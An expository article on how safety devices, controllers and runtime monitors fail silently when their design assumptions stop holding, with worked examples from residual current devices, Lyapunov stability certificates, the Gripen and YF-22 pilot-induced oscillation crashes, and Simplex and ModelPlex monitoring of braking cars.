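# How safety monitors, verifiers and reward models fail when their assumptions stop holding, and how this is detected

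## What it means for a safety guarantee to have limits

A safety device protects people only in the conditions it was designed for, and it can keep working exactly as built after those conditions have changed. For example, the residual current device in a household's electrical panel compares the current flowing out to a circuit with the current coming back, and cuts the power if some is missing, perhaps because it is running to earth through a person. Its sensor is a small transformer that responds to changes in current, so the cheapest design (type AC) suits ordinary alternating current. Solar panels and car chargers have since brought direct current into many homes, and direct current leaking to earth makes the sensor less responsive. Czapp, Tariq and Cieslik (2022), in *Behavior of Residual Current Devices at Earth Fault Currents with DC Component*, tested two type AC devices that should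 trip at 30 milliamperes. Neither was broken, and a householder would have noticed nothing wrong. But when a pulsing one-way current was added to a steady direct current, one device did not react at all, and the other needed as much as 2.3 amperes to trip, more than seventy times its rating.

The same thing happens in aircraft, hospitals and AI systems, and a few terms help to describe it. The *trusted component* is the part of a system that must work correctly for the safety argument to hold, such as a backup controller, an alarm, a mathematical proof about a program, or a model that watches another model's output. Its *guarantee* is a statement of what it ensures. An *assumption* is anything that must be true for the guarantee to follow, and the *domain of validity* is the set of conditions (states, inputs, hardware, training history) under which the guarantee holds. Manufacturers print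 symbols on the household device's case to show its domain. IET's *RCDs*, a guide for electricians, explains these symbols, from type AC up to type B, which also handles smooth direct current, but an installer who adds solar panels may never look at the symbols on the case.

A *silent lapse* occurs when a guarantee has stopped holding but the component still runs and gives no sign of it. A lapse does not necessarily cause an accident, because the device may well work outside the domain its guarantee covers. However, the guarantee is no longer a reason to rely on it. Czapp and colleagues also tested three of the somewhat better type A devices with 30 milliamperes of steady direct current. All three still tripped within their rating, although the standard calls for an extra detector when more than 6 milliamperes is likely. That detector senses direct current and is an example of an *assumption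 monitor*, which checks while the system runs whether a stated assumption still holds.

### What doubt about an assumption does to a claim

Written out in full, a guarantee is conditional: if A holds, harm is unlikely, where A stands for all the assumptions together. Anyone deciding whether to use the system needs the unconditional probability of harm. Harm comes either while A is true or while A is false, so

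P(harm) = P(harm and A) + P(harm and not A) ≤ P(harm and A) + P(not A).

The last step replaces "harm and not A" with the larger event "not A" because the guarantee gives no information about how often harm occurs when its assumptions are false.

Suppose a component fails once in a million uses while A holds, and there is a 1% chance that A is false. The first term is 0.99 × 0.000001 and the second is 0.01, for a total of 0.01000099. The argument as a whole therefore supports only a claim that the failure probability is about 1%, ten thousand times higher than the component's own figure. Halving the chance that A is false would almost halve the total, while making the component a thousand times more reliable would lower it by less than one in a million.

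*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) derives the same kind of bound for software. If an assessor has doubt x that the failure rate is below y, the probability of failure on the next use is at most x + y − xy. To support a rate of one in a thousand by arguing for one in ten thousand, the assessor needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure. Supporting a rate of one in a hundred thousand requires more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and his colleagues doubted that experts would ever express such confidence, or be believed if they did.

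The bound treats harm as certain whenever A is false, which is usually far too pessimistic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses a smaller probability instead. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The weakness of this calculation is that it requires the probability of harm when the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues concede is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw.

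One justified way to lower the estimated accident rate is to add a backup claim, as Strigini (2025) recommends in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*. This claim requires separate evidence that the accident rate stays below some higher limit even if the main figure is wrong. With a 10% doubt about the main figure and a backup limit of one in ten thousand, the doubt adds one in a hundred thousand to the estimate instead of one in ten.

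The other is experience. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an assessor who is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 5 demands in 10,000. Before any testing, the assessor can safely claim only a failure rate of about 105 in 10,000. After 50 demands without a failure, the figure falls to about 5.7 in 10,000. This large gain from little testing depends on a further assumption, that the 50 demands are statistically representative of real use. Testing can also reduce doubts about fixed facts, such as whether the programmers made a mistake, but it helps much less with a condition that holds through all 50 demands and changes afterwards. For example, a type AC device could pass every test its owner gave it in the years before the solar panels were installed.

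### Four kinds of assumption

How an assumption fails, and who could notice, depends on what the assumption is about. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues studied an underwater vehicle that a neural network steers along a pipeline on the sea floor. They used a verification tool to check, on a model of the vehicle and the sea around it, that the vehicle meets its mission requirements, and then listed the assumptions behind the result. One was that the vehicle is in a state from which the verification succeeded. Another, about the hardware and surroundings, was that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts, which a strong current can prevent.

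Other assumptions concern the *statistics of the inputs*. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a learned cone detector that found 2,334 of the 2,440 cones in its test data, or 95.66%. That rate applies on the road only to the extent that the images there resemble the test data, and no single image can show that they no longer do.

The remaining kind of assumption is about how a system was made or trained. Experts assessing the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain could not agree that the evidence, including the quality of the production process, supported the required failure rate of one in ten thousand demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that the regulators settled for one in a thousand after a review showed that the plant as a whole would still be safe enough, partly because a simpler hardware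 system backed up the software. For a learned model, the corresponding assumptions are about which examples it was trained on and which outputs its training rewarded. These can be the hardest to check from outside, since a sensor can measure a vehicle's position but only its makers may have records of how a program was produced.

People in some fields routinely write the domain down. In automated driving, they call it the "operational design domain", which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines as the operating conditions, such as place, weather and time of day, for which a driving system is designed.

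### Rushby's argument for monitoring assumptions

In *Runtime Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2008) expected software failures in certified systems to come mainly from violations of the assumptions behind their construction and certification. His reasons were that aviation standards had become good at showing that software matches its requirements, and that accidents seldom happened under operating conditions that designers had anticipated. The violations would come from oversight, unforeseen circumstances, or changes in the environment around unchanged software. Rushby supports this with experience and a handful of airliner incidents but does not count failures by cause, so it is best read as an informed forecast.

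The proposed remedy starts from the *assurance case*, a document that states the safety claims for a system, the evidence, and the argument connecting them. Rushby suggested writing its steps as theorems of the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

meaning that from the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ and the design S, the requirement R follows. With the assumptions on the page, engineers can ask what would make each one false and what would happen then. They can also build monitors for some of them. The assurance case thus tells designers what to watch. Watching whether each small piece of code meets its own requirements would add little, because certified code is generally correct at that level.

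Monitoring an assumption directly has a clear limit, which Rushby illustrates with a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005. A unit that supplies the autopilot with motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart procedure allowed for only one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random inputs, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. The assumption was definite enough to monitor, but a direct monitor would have had to detect faulty accelerometers. If engineers could always do that, they would have little need for fault tolerance. For such cases, Rushby suggests comparing the software's behaviour with its recorded behaviour in testing and raising an alarm if they differ.

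Later practice applies the idea by attaching measured indicators to the claims in a safety case, to assess whether the underlying assumptions still hold, though an assumption that nobody wrote down gets no indicator. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes the use of these indicators for automated vehicles. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) warns that indicators may miss an unacceptable number of violations, and that a safety case may be too big for indicators to cover all its branches.

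### Before use, during use and after a change

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages at which engineers can check a safety argument, with a robot that inspects a nuclear store as its example. Before use, engineers prove properties of a model of the robot. The paper carries out only this stage on its example and plans the other two. During use, monitors would compare sensor data with the argument's assumptions and reopen any claim whose assumption has failed. After a change, such as a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and redo the evidence where necessary.

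Different assumptions are best checked at different times. Those about manufacture or training are best checked before use, while the records and the people involved are still available. Those about things that vary are best checked during use, for example by testing a proved model against actual road conditions as a car drives, or by statistically comparing this month's hospital patients with earlier ones. A check after a change takes less effort but is easy to forget. The right time to check the household device was when the electrician wired in the solar panels.

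An alarm during use helps only if there is still time to intervene safely, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify the signal, threshold, response and response deadline for every assumption they monitor. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) adds that a reading taken now does not show that the assumption will hold throughout the next action. If an assumption can fail arbitrarily fast before something irreversible happens, periodic checks cannot guarantee catching the failure in time. Gopinath also wants monitors to report "unknown" separately from "established" and "violated", because missing or stale evidence is easily mistaken for a sign that the assumption holds.

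### False alarms, missed lapses and self-assessment

A monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a lapse. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of normal cases in which it raises an alarm, and its *recall* is the share of lapses it catches. Suppose A fails in 100 of 10,000 uses, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. It catches 90 lapses, misses 10, and raises 495 false alarms, so about 85% of its alarms are false. If every alarm leads to a safe stop, the 1% term in the bound shrinks to 0.1%, but operators may not keep stopping after the first few hundred false alarms.

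A false alarm can also do harm directly. In May 1997, the display system of an American Airlines Airbus A300 registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had programmed it to treat such a value as implausible and reset. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast, which put it outside the range where the plausibility check was valid. As Rushby recounts, the reset blanked the instruments while the pilots were trying to recover from a major upset.

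A component is often poor at detecting its own lapses. In the household device, direct current makes the transformer less sensitive, and the transformer is the only sensor, so nothing else inside can detect the loss. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 lost two engines over Europe with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier issued the commands, but one of its faults kept those commands from reaching the pumps. The backup systems stayed off because the computers did not indicate that both had failed. Separate monitors can have the same problem. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that advanced ones often rely on the same models of the vehicle and its perception that are in doubt.

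Gopinath argues that when a failed assumption triggers a switch to a fallback, the fallback's guarantee cannot simply rest on that same assumption. For the Boeing 777, Rushby suggested moving the autopilot to a different source of air data. Even a second unit with the same design and software would probably have had different sensor inputs, and might not have had two faulty accelerometers.

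## Linear controllers outside the range where the linear model holds

The equations that describe how an aircraft or a robot moves contain curves and limits that are hard to work with, so engineers usually design the controller that steadies it from straight-line approximations. These are accurate near one operating point, such as level flight at a given speed. The proof that the controller works assumes that the machine stays near that point. For a small system, engineers can calculate by hand how near it must stay.

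### A pendulum that a motor holds upright

Picture a rod balanced upright on a pivot, with a motor at the pivot to hold it there. Write θ for its angle from upright in radians, θ' for its angular speed and θ'' for its angular acceleration. In units that make the constants equal 1,

θ'' = sin θ + u,

where sin θ is gravity pulling the rod away from upright and u is the motor's torque.

To apply *linearization*, the designer picks an operating point, in this case the rod at rest upright with the motor off. At θ = 0 the curve sin θ has slope 1, so θ replaces sin θ and the equation becomes θ'' = θ + u. The error in this approximation is about 0.5% at 10° and under 5% at 30°. The designer then chooses a rule for the motor. If the rule is u = −2θ − 2θ', the linear model becomes θ'' = −θ − 2θ'. In this model, a rod released at rest from an angle θ₀ has angle θ₀(1 + t)e^(−t) at time t, which shrinks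 to zero however large θ₀ is.

A theorem that Aleksandr Lyapunov published in the 1890s, now known as his *indirect method*, extends part of this result to the real rod. The linear model's motions combine exponentials e^(λt), and here both values of λ are −1. If every λ has a negative real part, the real system also returns to the operating point from every start close enough to it. The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which the controller brings the system back. The indirect method proves only that this region contains some disc around the operating point, and that disc could be thirty degrees wide or a thousandth of a degree.

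If the motor's torque is limited to 0.5 in either direction, it delivers only 0.5 when the rule requires more, which engineers call *saturation*. Near upright the rule requires very little torque, so the limit doesn't change the linear model. Even a motor a thousand times weaker would have the same linear model and pass the same test.

To find what the limit does, add the angle and the speed to get z = θ + θ'. In the linear model,

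z' = θ' + θ'' = θ' + θ + u = z + u.

If z is above 0.5, z' stays positive even at full opposing torque, so z keeps growing and the rod falls. By symmetry, no allowed torque can recover the rod once |z| > 0.5. For a rod at rest, z equals θ, so the limit is 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. A rod moving outward reaches the limit at a smaller lean. At 0.2 radians (11.5°), for example, it can't be recovered if its outward speed is above 0.3.

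The true equation gives nearly the same answer. The motor can hold a resting rod only while sin θ is at most 0.5, or up to 30°. Neither limit appears in the linear model, which assumes unlimited torque. If the rod is released at 0.6 radians (34°), the linear model predicts a smooth return. But the control rule computes a torque of −1.2 and the motor delivers only −0.5, while gravity pulls outward with 0.565, so the rod falls and swings back and forth through the bottom. The lapse is silent because the controller keeps computing torques as designed.

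With unlimited torque, the same rule would return the true rod to upright from any angle, so the approximation sin θ ≈ θ is hardly the cause of the failure. The quantity θ'²/2 + θ² + cos θ − 1 is zero when the rod rests upright, positive in every other state, and falls whenever the rod moves. Since the rod cannot come to rest at any other angle, it ends upright.

### Certifying a region of attraction

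A quantity of that kind is called a *Lyapunov function*, usually written V. It is zero at the operating point, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every motion. A *level set* is the set of states where V is below some value c. If V decreases everywhere in a level set except at the operating point, every motion that starts inside stays inside and converges to the operating point, so the level set belongs to the region of attraction. The largest such level set is the best region that this V can certify.

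For the pendulum with the limited motor, one choice of V is θ² + z²/2. While |z| ≤ 0.25, the motor stays within its limit and the linear model gives V' = −θ² − θ'², which is negative. The largest level set inside that strip covers starts from rest at angles up to 8.3°. V also falls in part of the saturated range, and including that part extends the certified region to about 12.7°. The true limit is 30°, so the certificate is correct but quite conservative, and a V with a better shape would come closer.

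For larger systems with polynomial equations, *sum-of-squares programming* automates the search. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative. If a computer finds a sum of squares s for which −V' − s·(c − V) is also a sum of squares, then V' cannot be positive anywhere in the level set, and adding a small margin to the condition makes V strictly fall. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) used such a program to find a set of states that a spacecraft's backup controller never leaves. Torque limits made it hard to certify a large set in advance. The guarantee also assumes that disturbing torques stay within a stated range.

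Neural network controllers do not fit this method well, because their equations are usually not polynomials. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues, explains the main alternative. The verifier takes a box of states and computes a guaranteed lower bound on how much V falls at any state in the box. If the bound is positive, the box passes. If not, the verifier splits the box and computes bounds for the smaller boxes. It processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor and reports "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

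Verifying every box is still not enough, because the system could leave the checked area while V is falling. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) handles this for controllers that act in discrete steps by finding the lowest value of V among the states outside the checked area that a single step could reach, and certifying only level sets below that value.

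*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong et al., 2025) trained controllers together with their Lyapunov functions and measured the regions of attraction. For a pendulum with a weak motor, the region had nearly four times the volume of the best earlier result, and with a stronger motor it was about two and a half times larger again. Checking the pendulum, which has two state variables, took about 4 seconds, compared with 28 minutes using an older solver. Checking a cart balancing a pole, which has four, took about 21 hours. For a drone model with six, it took 58 hours to prove only that motions never leave a certain set.

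There was no proof for the quadrotor model, which has twelve variables. More than a million simulated flights from the proposed region all ended where they should, but a search often still found states where the Lyapunov function V did not decrease. The simulations are strong evidence, but not a certificate. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still describes verification as the main challenge, and proposes tighter bounds that account for how sharply the functions curve. All these certificates apply to a model's equations, so a region certified for a rod of one weight does not carry over to a heavier rod.

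### How a speed limit becomes a delay

An aircraft's control surfaces are limited in speed as well as angle, because their actuators can turn them only so many degrees per second. If the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster than a surface can follow, the surface moves at its maximum speed and lags behind the commanded angle. When the pilot reverses the stick, the surface keeps moving in the old direction until the commanded angle comes back to meet it, so the aircraft responds late.

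The size of the delay follows from a short calculation that Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, set out. Let the command be a sine wave with amplitude A and frequency ω, and let the surface's maximum speed be R. A badly limited surface traces a triangle wave. It travels in one direction for half a cycle, a time of π/ω, so its peak is πR/(2ω). It turns where it meets the command, which by then has passed its own peak by an angle φ and has dropped to A cos φ. Setting the two equal gives

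cos φ = (π/2) · R/(Aω).

A linear model has the same lag for large and small inputs, so it leaves out this effect. Designers do allow for some extra lag. According to *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997), the control system of a modern unstable fighter typically has a *phase margin* of 45°, meaning it tolerates another eighth of a cycle of lag before it starts to oscillate. By the formula, a command whose speed peaks at 2.2 times the surface's maximum adds that much lag.

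The pilot is part of the same loop. If the nose responds late, the pilot pushes harder, and the larger command lengthens the delay. A correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the motion it was meant to stop. Engineers call this a *pilot-induced oscillation*, though the pilot is usually unaware of causing it.

In an early case, the X-15 rocket plane oscillated severely in pitch just before landing on its first flight, in June 1959, with its tail surfaces moving at their maximum speed of 15 degrees per second. Klyde and Mitchell applied the standard linear criteria to the aircraft, and every one indicated that it should not be susceptible to such oscillations. The formula, however, shows that larger commands add lag. At the frequency of the oscillation, a 3° command stays within the surfaces' maximum speed and adds none. A 9° command adds about 37° of phase lag, and a 15° command adds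 about 62°, which is a delay of a third of a second.

Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School tested the effect in flight in 1997, using an aircraft whose computers could imitate other designs. Two of the designs responded identically to the pilot as long as the elevator could move fast enough. One had a naturally stable airframe, and the other had an unstable airframe that software stabilised. The students lowered the elevator's speed limit in stages from 157 to 10 degrees per second. The naturally stable design never oscillated, while the unstable one had at least one growing oscillation at every reduced limit. Only three pilots took part, but the two designs had very different regions of attraction despite their identical linear behaviour.

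Testing can miss such a weakness if the test pilots make only gentle control inputs. In a later simulator study that Klyde and Mitchell describe, seven pilots flew the unstable design with a rate limit of 20 degrees per second. Six lost control, but the seventh flew it twice without reaching the limit. A manufacturer who relied on that pilot's opinion might have built the aircraft.

### The Gripen crashes

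Saab's JAS 39 Gripen also has an unstable airframe. Its computers constantly move the control surfaces to keep it steady. The surfaces can move only so fast, and that limit applies to the computers' corrections and the pilot's commands combined. The first prototype crashed in February 1989. The first production aircraft crashed with the same pilot on 8 August 1993, during a display over central Stockholm. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), from Sweden's accident investigation board, SHK, attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

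In 1993 the pilot was coming out of a slow, steep left turn and moved the stick right and forward to level the wings. The aircraft rolled faster than he expected and went past level. He corrected left and pushed further forward, which drove the control surfaces to their maximum speed. The delays grew, and pilot and aircraft began to oscillate in roll and pitch together. Then he pulled back hard just as the stabilising computers were also commanding the nose up. The nose shot up and the aircraft stalled. About 2.5 seconds passed between the start of the recovery and the loss of control. The pilot ejected unhurt, and about fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, mostly slight.

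SHK described a "cliff effect", in which the Gripen handled normally until it became uncontrollable, and the pilot could not feel through the stick how close that point was. The pilot had slightly exceeded the permitted 20° angle between the aircraft's axis and the oncoming air, but simulations after the crash showed that the aircraft could stall in the same way at considerably smaller angles.

The aircraft did have a monitor for this assumption, a warning to test pilots that the surfaces had been moving at maximum speed. Saab had delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms from certain sensors, without analysing how the delay would affect each one. The pilot heard the warning about 2.2 seconds after a surface first reached its maximum speed and one second after he began the final pull, too late to save the aircraft with the stick. Without the added delay, the warning would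 have come as he began that pull, though it is doubtful that a pilot could have understood it and let go in time. SHK also questioned whether such a warning was clear enough for a critical moment. A few months before the accident, after evaluation flights, the Swedish defence procurement agency FMV had recommended lowering the warning's level or removing it, because it disturbed pilots in hard manoeuvres while the handling still felt normal.

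A test engineer had already found the weakness during simulator work on that generation of software, when a few full stick movements made the aircraft stall. A test pilot reproduced the stall with more difficulty and judged the margin sufficient, and the deviation report was closed with "No action" ticked. The safety argument rested on the assumption that pilots do not normally steer like that, and the flight manual did not mention the stall. SHK considered the judgement reasonable, but thought that what Saab knew about the speed limits of the control surfaces should have prompted a deeper analysis. Saab's own simulations had shown that handling became very poor once the surfaces spent more than about 2% of the time at maximum speed. In a comparison, all three pilots moved the stick less in the simulator than in real landings.

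The production aircraft also differed from what Saab had validated. Its stick could move 9° to each side, while the software validation specified 7°. The stick needed 20% less force than a prototype's, and the aircraft was more than 10% lighter than the prototypes. SHK could not determine the effect of each difference, but concluded that together they had contributed.

### The YF-22 crash

The YF-22, prototype of the American F-22 fighter, crashed in 1992 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Report Pinpoints Factors Leading to YF-22 Crash* (Dornheim, Aviation Week, 1992) summarises the Air Force investigation. The pilot was climbing away from a low pass with thrust vectoring on, which tilts the engine exhaust to help steer. When he retracted the landing gear with the stick fully forward, the aircraft switched to more sensitive control laws. The same stick position now commanded a pitch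 rate of 10.5 degrees per second instead of 2.6.

Early in the oscillation, the combined lag of the pilot, control surfaces and aircraft was 0.55 seconds, half the 1.1-second period. The surfaces were moving at their software limit of 60 degrees per second, which added another 0.3 seconds. The aircraft had been only 40 feet up, and it hit the runway 7.5 seconds after the oscillation began. The investigators found no malfunction, although the pilot had thought something was broken. In simulator tests, the oscillation died out quickly when the pilot let go of the stick.

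The range in which the aircraft's controller was valid was partly written down. The test flight card required thrust vectoring to be off for landing, but the flight manual had no such restriction, and not everyone on the programme knew about the card. Two lead test engineers regarded the instruction as a leftover and would have dropped it on request. The flight control engineers wanted vectoring off at low altitude but issued no operating limit because they knew of no specific reason for one. David Moorhouse, who led the engineering evaluation, told the magazine that "it's typical to not check for PIO [pilot-induced oscillation] during design".

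### Official findings and later commentary

SHK attributed the Stockholm crash to an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot give commands that the control surfaces could not carry out in time. It regarded the unexpectedly fast roll as the trigger. The Air Force investigators mainly blamed the YF-22's sensitive control laws and the gear retraction, and found that the control surfaces' speed limit made the oscillation worse.

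Klyde and Mitchell recall speculation after the crashes that limits on how fast the control surfaces could move triggered most such oscillations in aircraft with electronic controls. But research in the 1990s found that reaching the limit can start an oscillation, that an oscillation can push the surfaces to the limit, and that some aircraft reach the limit without oscillating. Hanke (1998), in *Phase compensation*, still called the lag added by the limit the primary cause of the instability. That explanation fits the Gripen better than the YF-22, where the other lags already added up to half a cycle.

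A Swedish parliamentary commission that examined how the authorities had handled the Gripen's problems found that the government should have told parliament more clearly about the control-system problems in the years before the 1989 crash (FV-nytt, *Positivt innehåll*, 1994).

### What changed afterwards

Saab and FMV proposed removing the delay on the warning, softening the aircraft's response, and tightening the rules for validation and for handling deviation reports. Saab then changed how the software limits the speed of the control surfaces, using a method called *compensated rate limiting*. The patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system* describes how it works. The software compares the speed-limited signal with the unlimited one, filters the difference and subtracts it from the pilot's command. When the pilot reverses the stick, the surface now reverses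 almost at once, even if it never reached the earlier command. FlightGlobal reported that the new software had eleven such filters, covering pitch, roll and yaw.

Saab's engineers tested the method in simulators and in flight before using it in production aircraft. It adds a little delay of its own. Klyde and Mitchell consider all such filters patches. A faster surface or a more stable airframe would enlarge the region, but both require expensive changes to the aircraft.

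French engineers told SHK about a more thorough check. For the Rafale fighter, they recorded how pilots moved the controls and replayed the recordings automatically throughout the range of flight conditions to find every case where the aircraft came near a physical limit. They then restricted the pilot's commands in software to prevent those cases, and accepted some loss of performance. SHK recommended more test flights with realistic military tasks, to judge pilot and aircraft together.

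The YF-22 crash led to a US Air Force research programme. *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995) extended the linear analysis to include rate limiting. Two years later, a National Research Council committee sorted pilot-induced oscillations into three categories: linear oscillations, those involving a limit on control-surface speed or position, and those involving abrupt changes such as a switch of control mode. Manufacturers could therefore no longer treat a good result on the linear criteria as covering all three.

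The problem nevertheless came back in the YF-22's successor, the F/A-22. In September 2004, one flew through another fighter's wake and began a growing oscillation in pitch. FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe* reports that the tail surfaces moved at maximum speed throughout but did not stop the oscillation. The aircraft landed safely. The investigation board found that a deficiency in the flight control system had let the aircraft exceed its set limits, according to the U.S. Air Force's *flight control deficiency causes Raptor damage* (2005).

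## A braking system that checks its own model of the road

Self-driving cars and robots often use neural networks and other controllers that are too complicated to prove safe. Engineers can still guarantee safety by adding a simple controller that they have proved safe, and switching to it before the complicated one causes an accident. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the car and the road, so the guarantee no longer holds if the road is more slippery than the model allows. Software in the car can detect this by checking whether the car's actual motion fits the model, but it may correctly detect a mismatch too late for the car to stop.

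### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. The unverified controller normally drives. The trusted fallback might brake as hard as it can. A switch checks each command and hands control to the fallback if the command could put the car in a situation where the fallback could no longer prevent a crash.

The safety argument assumes nothing about the unverified controller, which may issue any command. The fallback's guarantee holds only if the brakes slow the car as much as the model predicts and the car is still in a state from which braking works (the equivalent of a region of attraction). The switch calculates those states from the same predicted braking, and it also relies on accurate sensors and a limit on the time between checks. If the brakes are weaker than predicted, the switch and the fallback fail together, because the switch acts too late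 and leaves the fallback less room than it needs.

A variant called *black-box Simplex* does not require a proof that the fallback is safe, so the fallback can be a neural network too. Before the car carries out a command, the fallback must supply a plan for bringing the car to safety afterwards. A checker then predicts where the command and the plan together could take the car. If every predicted path is safe, the car carries out the command and keeps the plan in reserve. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed. A bad plan may reduce performance, but it does not cause a crash. The checks have to finish within each control cycle, which can be demanding. They also predict the car's motion from a model, so if the model assumes more grip than the road has, they would approve a plan that depends on that extra grip.

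### Turning a proof into a test of the physics

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, added a check on the physics. Their method starts from a proof in KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. The proved statement has the form

A → [α*] S.

Here α is one cycle of the model, in which the controller chooses a command and the car then moves according to the equations of motion. The star stands for any number of cycles. The formula means that if A holds at the start, S holds after every possible run. S might be that the car has not hit an obstacle. The proof relies on an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, guarantees S, and stays true through every cycle. A suitable invariant is that the car's stopping distance is shorter than its distance to the obstacle.

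An alarm that monitored S itself would sound at the moment of the crash. ModelPlex instead tests whether the model allows any run from the previously measured state to the current one. KeYmaera X works through the equations of motion in advance, so that only arithmetic remains to be done on the road. For a car braking at 8 m/s², the test is

v⁺ = v − 8t and x⁺ = x + vt − 4t², with 0 ≤ t ≤ ε,

where v and x are the previous speed and position, v⁺ and x⁺ are the new ones, t is the time between them, and ε is the longest time the model allows between checks. Engineers add some tolerance, because the model leaves out small physical effects. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended the chain of proofs down to the machine code and tried the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware.

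ModelPlex produces several monitors that run at different moments. The *controller monitor* checks each command before the car carries it out, and the fallback takes over if the verified model does not allow the command. The *model monitor* compares measurements with the model after the car has moved, so it can detect weak brakes only from their effect. A *prediction monitor* checks whether the next cycle could become unsafe if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount.

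*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) illustrates the need for such checks with a proof that a dropped ball never bounces higher than its starting point. The proof is correct, but for simplicity it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball rebounds more slowly, which violates both the controller monitor and the model monitor. The false assumption does no harm in this case because the real ball also stays below its starting point.

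If the car starts with the invariant true and the monitor passes at every cycle, the correctness theorem guarantees that every measured state is safe, whatever software chose the commands. This guarantee extends to future states only while the car keeps behaving like the model. To cover the moments between measurements, or to guarantee that the fallback works after a mismatch, Mitsch and Platzer have to assume a limit on how far the real physics can deviate from the model. Without that limit, the fallback is only a best effort.

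*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) later proved what the fallback can achieve when a monitor's check fails. If the controller monitor rejects a command, the fallback can replace it before it has any physical effect, and the invariant stays true as long as the physics match the model. The theorem for a failed model monitor check is weaker. It shows that the car would have stayed safe if the fallback had acted from the last good state and the physics had matched the model. By the time a measurement reveals the mismatch, the car has left that state and the actual physics differ from the model's.

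### Weak brakes, detected too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a stationary obstacle is 30 m away. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v needs v²/(2b) to stop. The model assumes braking at 8 m/s², which gives 25 m, so the invariant holds with 5 m to spare. The car brakes as hard as it can, but the wet road allows only 5 m/s², so the car needs 40 m. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s.

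The controller monitor never raises an alarm, because the model always allows braking. The model monitor makes its first comparison after 0.1 s. The speed should have dropped by 0.8 m/s but has dropped by only 0.5 m/s, so the monitor correctly reports that the proof no longer applies. By then the car has 28 m left and needs 38 m to stop from 19.5 m/s.

A faster monitor would not have helped. Full braking shortens the remaining distance and the distance the car still needs to stop by the same amount, so the car is 10 m short throughout. The last chance to stop in time came 40 m from the obstacle, half a second before the car began to brake, when the monitor had no braking to measure. A designer has to establish separately that the system can detect a failed assumption and that it can recover from it. The fallback still halves the speed at impact, which could matter a great deal to the people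 in the car, but the proof was supposed to rule out a collision.

Imperfect sensors can delay detection further. If each speed reading may be off by up to 0.2 m/s, the difference between two readings may be off by 0.4 m/s, so a monitor that compares only successive readings has to accept a shortfall of 0.3 m/s. If the readings are accurate, every successive pair shows this shortfall and the monitor never raises an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer address this by carrying forward the range of true values that fits all the readings so far. In this example, no starting speed fits the first three readings, so the monitor would report the mismatch after 0.2 s.

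### Margins and earlier tests

One solution is to prove safety for weaker brakes from the start. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this for a robot on ground that may be slippery. In their model, the robot gets only a fraction of the acceleration or braking it commands. The fraction can change at every cycle but never falls below a known minimum Δ. In the worst case, the robot speeds up on good ground and then has to brake on slippery ground. For a stationary obstacle, their safe distance becomes

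v²/(2bΔ) + (A/(bΔ) + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where A is the maximum acceleration and b is the full braking rate. The first term is the stopping distance with the weakest brakes. The second is the extra room the robot needs if it accelerates for one more cycle before braking.

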